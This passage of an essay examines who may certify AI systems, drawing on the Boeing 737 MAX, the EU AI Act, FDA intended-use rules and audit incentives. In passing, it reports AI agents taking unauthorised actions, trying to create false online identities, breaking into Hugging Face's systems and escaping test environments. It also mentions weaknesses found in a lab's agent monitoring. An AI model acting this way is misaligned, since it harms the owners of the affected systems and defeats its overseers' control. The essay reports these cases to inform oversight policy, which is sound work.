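Complaints are a biased sample, however. Users report the faults they notice, so a plausible summary with a wrong dose may attract fewer complaints than a clumsy but accurate one. Estimating how common a fault is requires checking a random sample of outputs, which is easier for a developer or hospital with complete records.

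Independent testers can bring a different perspective. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create false online identities.

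Even outsiders who work on site don't get everything the staff have. In the summer of 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They could not query the main model involved, and the material was so extensive that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

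### When a company disagrees with itself

A developer's knowledge is spread among its staff. Complaints may go to people who don't know what changed in training, and may never reach those who assemble the training data. Anthropic had both the Russian answers and the faulty examples that explained them, but it understood the problem only after researchers connected the two.

Colleagues can also draw different conclusions from similar evidence. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Fortune (2026) quoted an insider as saying that "the more senior the employee,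 the more concerned they are", although several of Mills's sources thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

Anonymous sources can't show what share of the staff holds each view, and people worried enough to speak to a reporter may not be typical. Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, which test results can't settle. But the reports do show that people with access to the same model can reach different conclusions about it. When a company announces that a model is safe to release, it reports the conclusion of the people with the authority to decide, and some of its engineers may have seen the same results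 and disagree.

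## Who may certify what a system is for and what it cannot do

When a company announces that its model is safe to release, it states what the model is for, vouches for the evidence about what the model does, and decides that the remaining risk is small enough for other people to bear. It may be entitled to do one of these without being entitled to do the others.

### Declaring, attesting and accepting risk

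*Declaring a purpose* sets a standard. When the hospital's developer writes that its system is for discharge summaries, no test can prove that statement wrong, although the developer's advertisements might contradict it. The developer needs to know only its own plans. A teacher who works out a new way to use a chatbot can also declare a purpose.

*Attesting to evidence* means telling others that they can rely on a factual claim, such as "this system omits a medicine from no more than one summary in fifty". The claim may be false, so whoever attests to it needs to know how the testers chose the summaries, who checked them and what has changed since the test.

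*Accepting the remaining risk* requires the right to decide for the people affected, as well as knowledge. Suppose everyone agrees that one summary in fifty omits a medicine. A hospital that sends 500 summaries a week will send about ten incomplete ones, unless a clinician catches them. More testing could refine this estimate but not settle whether ten a week is acceptable. That depends on how much harm the omissions do, how often tired doctors make the same mistake, and who has the right to choose for the patients. A patient can accept a risk to herself, but someone who accepts it for thousands of others needs their consent, or authority from a law or a public body that answers to them. Neither a developer nor an expert auditor gains that authority by understanding the system better than the patients do.

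Manufacturers, such as knife makers, impose risks on strangers all the time. Their right to do so comes from legislatures, within limits and subject to lawsuits, and not from their expertise. Knowledge still matters, since nobody can responsibly accept a risk they don't understand.

### When the best-informed party is a poor certifier

Even for attesting to evidence, the party that knows most may not be the best choice. A certificate is informative only if its issuer would probably have refused it to a bad system:

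odds after the certificate = odds before × P(certificate | system meets the requirement) / P(certificate | system fails it)

Consider two certifiers, with invented numbers:

| | Developer | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a system that meets the requirement | 99% | 90% |
| Certifies a system that fails it | 50% | 15% |
| Probability that a certified system meets it, if 80% of all systems do | 89% | 96% |

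A developer may know exactly which systems fail but still certify half of them because a launch date is close. In that case, an outside tester's certificate is more reliable, even though the tester mistakenly passes some bad systems and fails some good ones. The developer's certificate would be more reliable if the tester knew so little that it passed most bad systems, or if heavy penalties made the developer report what it knew.

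A conflict of interest can do damage without anyone lying, for instance by making a developer less willing to question a reassuring test result.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. These employees stay on the company's payroll but act for the FAA when they approve a design or a test. The reasoning resembles the argument from making. Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft better than officials do, and the FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to match them.

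Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that people inside Boeing had known about the danger. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 company survey, about two in five respondents in this role said they had felt undue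 pressure.

The Boeing case is strong evidence against letting developers certify a system just because they know it best. But moving the decision to the government would not have been enough, because FAA officials depended on Boeing for their facts. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials who set training requirements, though a jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

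After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency itself decided to warn pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It had the legal authority to do so, but its judgement was poor, and passengers did not know about the estimate. Legitimate authority at least gives the public someone to hold responsible. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and strengthened their protection from interference.

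The FAA had detailed airworthiness standards to certify aircraft against, an advantage that AI certifiers lack. Boeing's employees could not choose those standards, although they could hide how the aircraft measured up to them.

### "Intended purpose" in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system defines its intended purpose in the provider's own documents, and so largely chooses which rules apply. A system is "high-risk", and has to meet strict requirements, if its intended purpose is on a list that includes uses in education and border control. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product that requires outside assessment, or a safety component of one.

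The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this choice. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will be "deemed" to include them. A disclaimer in the terms of service will not help if the advertising promotes a use that the disclaimer forbids. The draft sensibly treats a declaration of purpose as something a company makes through all its public material, though the draft is not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

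Providers have less control over the consequences of failure. A component counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission describes the provider's control as "high" under the first test and "lower" under the second, which depends on how the system behaves. In its example, an AI system meant to make a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is still a safety component if its failure could fill the house with carbon monoxide. Amendments in July 2026 narrowed the definition by excluding systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance. Systems whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still count, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

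The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when managing risks. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of this term for relying on an intended purpose without explaining whose intention counts. The Act's definition of intended purpose does name the provider, so the harder problem is deciding what is foreseeable. The provider of a product with an open text box can foresee almost any request in general terms, but few in detail.

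Anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but a company screens CVs with it anyway. One lawyer called this a "massive time bomb", because the company might become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

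This rule resembles the ICE theory, under which anyone who works out and passes on a new plan for use becomes a designer. But the new provider may lack the evidence its duties require. The Act normally requires the original provider to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly said that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer's disclaimer can therefore leave a hospital responsible for proving things about a system whose records it has no right to see.

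The law classifies general-purpose *models* by their abilities, however a company sells them, so a company can't take its model out of the category by declaring a narrow purpose. The European Commission's page of definitions also describes "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of models that pose systemic risks have to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. To know which of these duties apply, a company has to find out what its model can do.

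### "Intended use" in American law

American medical-device law also starts from intention, but it lets regulators infer that intention from conduct. The federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Advertisements, statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale can all show this intent. A company's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it never advertised may also count as evidence.

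The regulation makes an exception for devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised or exempted from advance review. The maker of such a device is not treated as intending a new use merely because it knows that doctors use the device in another way. The intended use can also change after the sale, and a distributor that intends a different use from the manufacturer's must supply suitable labelling.

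Software that advises clinicians has its own exemption, which Congress created in 2016. Roughly, such software is not a device if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and is meant to support clinicians who can review the basis of its recommendations themselves. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). Under the new guidance, the agency intends not to enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define that phrase. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the head of the FDA presented the changes as promoting innovation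 in AI.

### Models that gave device-like advice

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) shows how far a product's output can depart from its declared purpose. The study tested GPT-4 and Llama-3, neither of which the FDA had authorised for clinical advice. The researchers told each model that it was not an authorised device, that it had to stay within the FDA's criteria for non-device software, and that it should not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

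The researchers then asked about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose. In the last request, the user pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran each of five clinical settings five times, so every percentage below represents 25 responses. They repeated the procedure with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

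| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care (final answers) | 0% device-like | 0% device-like |
| Emergency, either prompt | 100% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern", short prompt | 80% | 36% |
| "Desperate intern", prompt with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

Both models followed the rule when little was at stake, but GPT-4 broke it every time in an emergency. GPT-4 broke the rule less often after the intern's plea, which was meant to push the models into breaking it. The extra examples did not change the overall rates of rule-breaking in emergencies.

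Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to reconcile with their list of selected answers, in which Llama-3 recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. The study also covers only five scenarios, two older models and the FDA's earlier guidance, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

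These results show that a model can act outside its declared purpose even when someone instructs it to keep to that purpose. They do not show that GPT-4 was legally a medical device, because Weissman and colleagues deliberately ignored whether anyone intended or permitted the use.

Some writers think regulators should therefore give more weight to what a product does. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that language models with therapy-like functions should count as medical devices. Martin and Peile argue in *AI in Medicine* that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health already includes diagnosis from symptoms. But a general model can imitate nearly every regulated service, so a purely behavioural test could classify it as a medical device, a legal adviser and a flight instructor at once. Weissman and colleagues suggest either better methods of confining a model to an approved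 use or a new authorisation for "generalized" decision support. They admit that nobody knows the best way to assess a system with such a broad purpose.

### The hospital under both systems of law

In Europe, the hospital's summariser may not be high-risk while people use it only for summaries. Diagnostic software generally is, because EU medical-device rules generally require an outside body to assess it. If the developer's sales material showed doctors asking for diagnoses, authorities could treat diagnosis as part of the intended purpose despite the warning in the instructions. If the hospital wrote its own protocol for diagnostic use, it would probably become the provider. The outcome is less clear if individual doctors start pasting in notes for diagnosis and managers do nothing.

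The AI Act's high-risk duties for regulated products will not apply until 2 August 2028, but medical-device law already applies. Few products built on language models seem to have cleared it so far. According to *Blocking the Reflection*, only one system built on a language model for advice about individual patients had the status of a medical device in the EU in January 2026.

In the United States, the developer's warning would be evidence of its intention but would not be conclusive. If its sales staff learned that ward staff wanted the system for diagnosis and sold more licences on that basis, the FDA could infer a new intended use. The exception for known off-label use might not help the developer, because it covers devices the agency has authorised or exempted. However, the diagnostic function might not make the system a device, because a list of possible diagnoses, with reasons a doctor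 can check against the notes, could fall under the 2016 exemption.

A system that answers the same questions for the same doctors could therefore require independent assessment in Europe but be unregulated in the United States. Neither classification is evidence of how often the system misses a rare disease.

### Who checks the evidence in Europe

*Conformity assessment* is the AI Act's term for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Ferrario explains that providers of high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product either carry out an internal control procedure or go to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a public authority has designated. In both cases the provider puts a CE marking on the system to indicate that it complies, so buyers can't tell from the marking alone whether an outsider has checked it.

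Each sector has its own rules for regulated products. Manufacturers can usually assess simple, low-risk products themselves, but they can assess certain toys and machines only if they follow published standards that cover all relevant safety requirements. This is a reasonable compromise, since a detailed standard leaves a self-interested assessor less room for judgement. AI does not yet have a full set of such standards, and Orrick reports that difficulty producing them helped delay the high-risk rules. The July amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for the conformity assessments of systems it alone supervises, such as those built by the same company as the underlying model.

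General-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their obligations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. For models that pose systemic risks, the code calls for evaluation by qualified, independent evaluators as well as by the company. A company can skip the independent evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception is practical but risky, because it would let the companies that most need independent evaluation go without it when evaluators are scarce.

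Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluators and give them access to source code.

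The first test of these powers concerns the agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, although a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

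Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, developers alone decide what risks to impose on outsiders, such as the owners of the hacked systems, during testing.

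### State laws and the argument over licences

American state laws mostly let developers vouch for their own models and punish them for misleading the public. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a model. New York passed a similar law in 2025.

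In terms of the earlier calculation, such laws are meant to make developers less likely to certify a system that fails. They can work only if someone can discover that a statement was false, which is why incident reporting and protecting employees who speak out matter so much.

In Congress, the dispute is partly about who may evaluate AI systems. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so developers would keep the power to accept any risk below that threshold. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

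Licensing evaluators would let the government exclude incompetent ones and revoke the licences of those who approve everything. But the field is small, and strict entry rules could leave a few established firms with all the work, or let officials shut out critics. A better rule might require a licence only for evaluations that have legal effect, and let anyone test a model and publish the results.

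### Comparing the certifiers

The developer can test earliest and with the most complete records. But as the Boeing case exposed, the people who find a problem work for the people who want to sell the product. A developer is most credible when it admits something against its own interest, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its model.

Auditors who work for several companies can learn from all of them and have a reputation to protect, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes a bad system 15% of the time. If a developer can quietly hire four such auditors, whose errors are independent, and publish only the most favourable report, the chance of getting at least one false pass rises to 1 − 0.85<sup>4</sup>, or about 48%. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they commission would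 remove much of this advantage.

There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured pollution at factories. Auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than what a language model cannot do, but AI auditing could adopt the same three changes.

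Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and they can use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks that no private auditor should have. But they may lack staff or need a company's goodwill to get access. Political interests can also affect them, particularly when they assess a foreign rival's model, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. Official approval may also establish less than the public supposes. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Researchers had tested only three for whether they improved patients' health. Manufacturers needed to show only that a device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

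Deployers know the conditions in which people will use the system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, had its clinical team test GPT-4o locally before its clinicians used it for advice during consultations. A local test can catch problems with local diseases, abbreviations and habits that a developer abroad would miss. But it may be very small. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* used ten neurology cases to test diagnosis and treatment plans. Even if a model handled all ten correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A hospital that hopes to save money on paperwork also has an interest in a good result, while its patients bear much of the risk.

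No single certifier has all the access, independence and local knowledge that the hospital's patients would want, but the work can be divided. The developer declares the purpose and hands over its records. An auditor the developer did not choose repeats the important tests and looks for failures the developer left out. The hospital checks the system on its own notes, and a public authority sets the acceptable error rate in advance. This arrangement costs more, and everyone may assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. Each party therefore needs to certify a specific claim, or several partial checks will look like a complete one.

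### When an updated model is no longer the certified one

A certificate applies to a particular system, and AI systems change often. Ferrario imagines software that helps an emergency department decide which patients to treat first. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Its accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a new assessment. The answer affects all twelve institutions that have bought licences.

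Under the AI Act, a certified system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider described and assessed in advance do not count. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the FDA similarly allows pre-authorised updates within set bounds. Both rules suit planned monthly retraining on new data but are harder to apply to a language model, because a provider can describe how it will train an update without knowing what the update will do.

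Ferrario proposes a stricter test, under which a system remains the same system only if it keeps its function, commitments and level of trustworthiness. His simple accuracy scale has boundaries at 0.7 and 0.9, so a system that improves from 0.89 to 0.91 becomes a different system, while one that declines from 0.89 to 0.71 remains the same. He recommends such bands so that small fluctuations don't trigger a new assessment. Providers could choose better boundaries, but a small change across any boundary will still create a different system, while a larger change within a band will not.

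After an update, certification depends on whether the old evidence still supports the claim, not on whether the system is still the same thing. Changing the colour of a button leaves the evidence about missing medicines intact, but a small amount of fine-tuning may not. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold would be a poor test of whether a certificate remains valid, though it may be a sensible way to allocate legal duties. Fine-tuning typically uses a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and the experiments on insecure code showed that it can change a model's behaviour in unrelated conversations.

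Testers also need to compare each update with the version that was originally certified, not just with the previous version. If each monthly update is allowed to lower accuracy by one percentage point from the previous version, a system that began at 95% could fall to 83% in a year without failing a single comparison. The study of FDA-cleared devices found a similar weakness, in which gaps in the evidence passed from one device to the next because each was claimed to be equivalent to an earlier one.

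### What an honest certificate would state

A useful certificate makes claims narrow enough for someone to refute. Ferrario's checklist for auditors includes the intended purpose, explicit exclusions, test methods, acceptance thresholds, version identifiers and the events that should trigger another check. A certificate for the hospital's system could include these items and the conditions that make a claim about a limit testable. The details of the hospital example are all invented.

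| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with digital fingerprints of the weights, standing instructions, filters and connected software |
| Purpose and conditions | Drafting discharge summaries from English notes on eight adult wards; a clinician reads every draft |
| Reliability claim and error bound | One of 240 randomly chosen drafts omitted a current medicine; the 95% upper bound is 2% |
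| Claim about a limit | With the best of 20 prompts, the system listed the right disease in 15 of 100 old rare-disease cases; the 95% upper bound is about 22% |
| Elicitation effort | One attempt per case, ten suggestions, no internet access, no fine-tuning |
| Not tested | Psychiatric notes, children's notes, other languages |
| Testers | Two pharmacists and an outside laboratory, paid from a central fund, with access to the system but not its weights |
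| Acceptance of risk | The health authority set the limit of one omission in fifty; the hospital's medical director approved use within it |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier after any change to the listed version or conditions |

The two performance claims need different prompts. To measure reliability, testers should use the prompt that staff will use, since a better one would make the system look safer than it is. To establish a limit, they should report the best prompt they found and how hard they looked for it. The bound of 22% covers only the effort listed in the certificate, so it doesn't rule out better results after fine-tuning. The certificate also names the person who accepted the risk separately from the people who measured it. Patients who object to one omission in fifty should therefore complain to the health authority, not the pharmacists.

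A certificate needs an expiry date even if nobody changes the system, because wards change and people find better ways to use a model. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes periodic revalidation for some AI devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Claims about what AI in general cannot do may need to expire even sooner. Tomokiyo's report that AI had failed at a simple cipher dates from February or early March 2026. A six-month certificate based on it would have expired just before people began solving most of the ciphers on his list.
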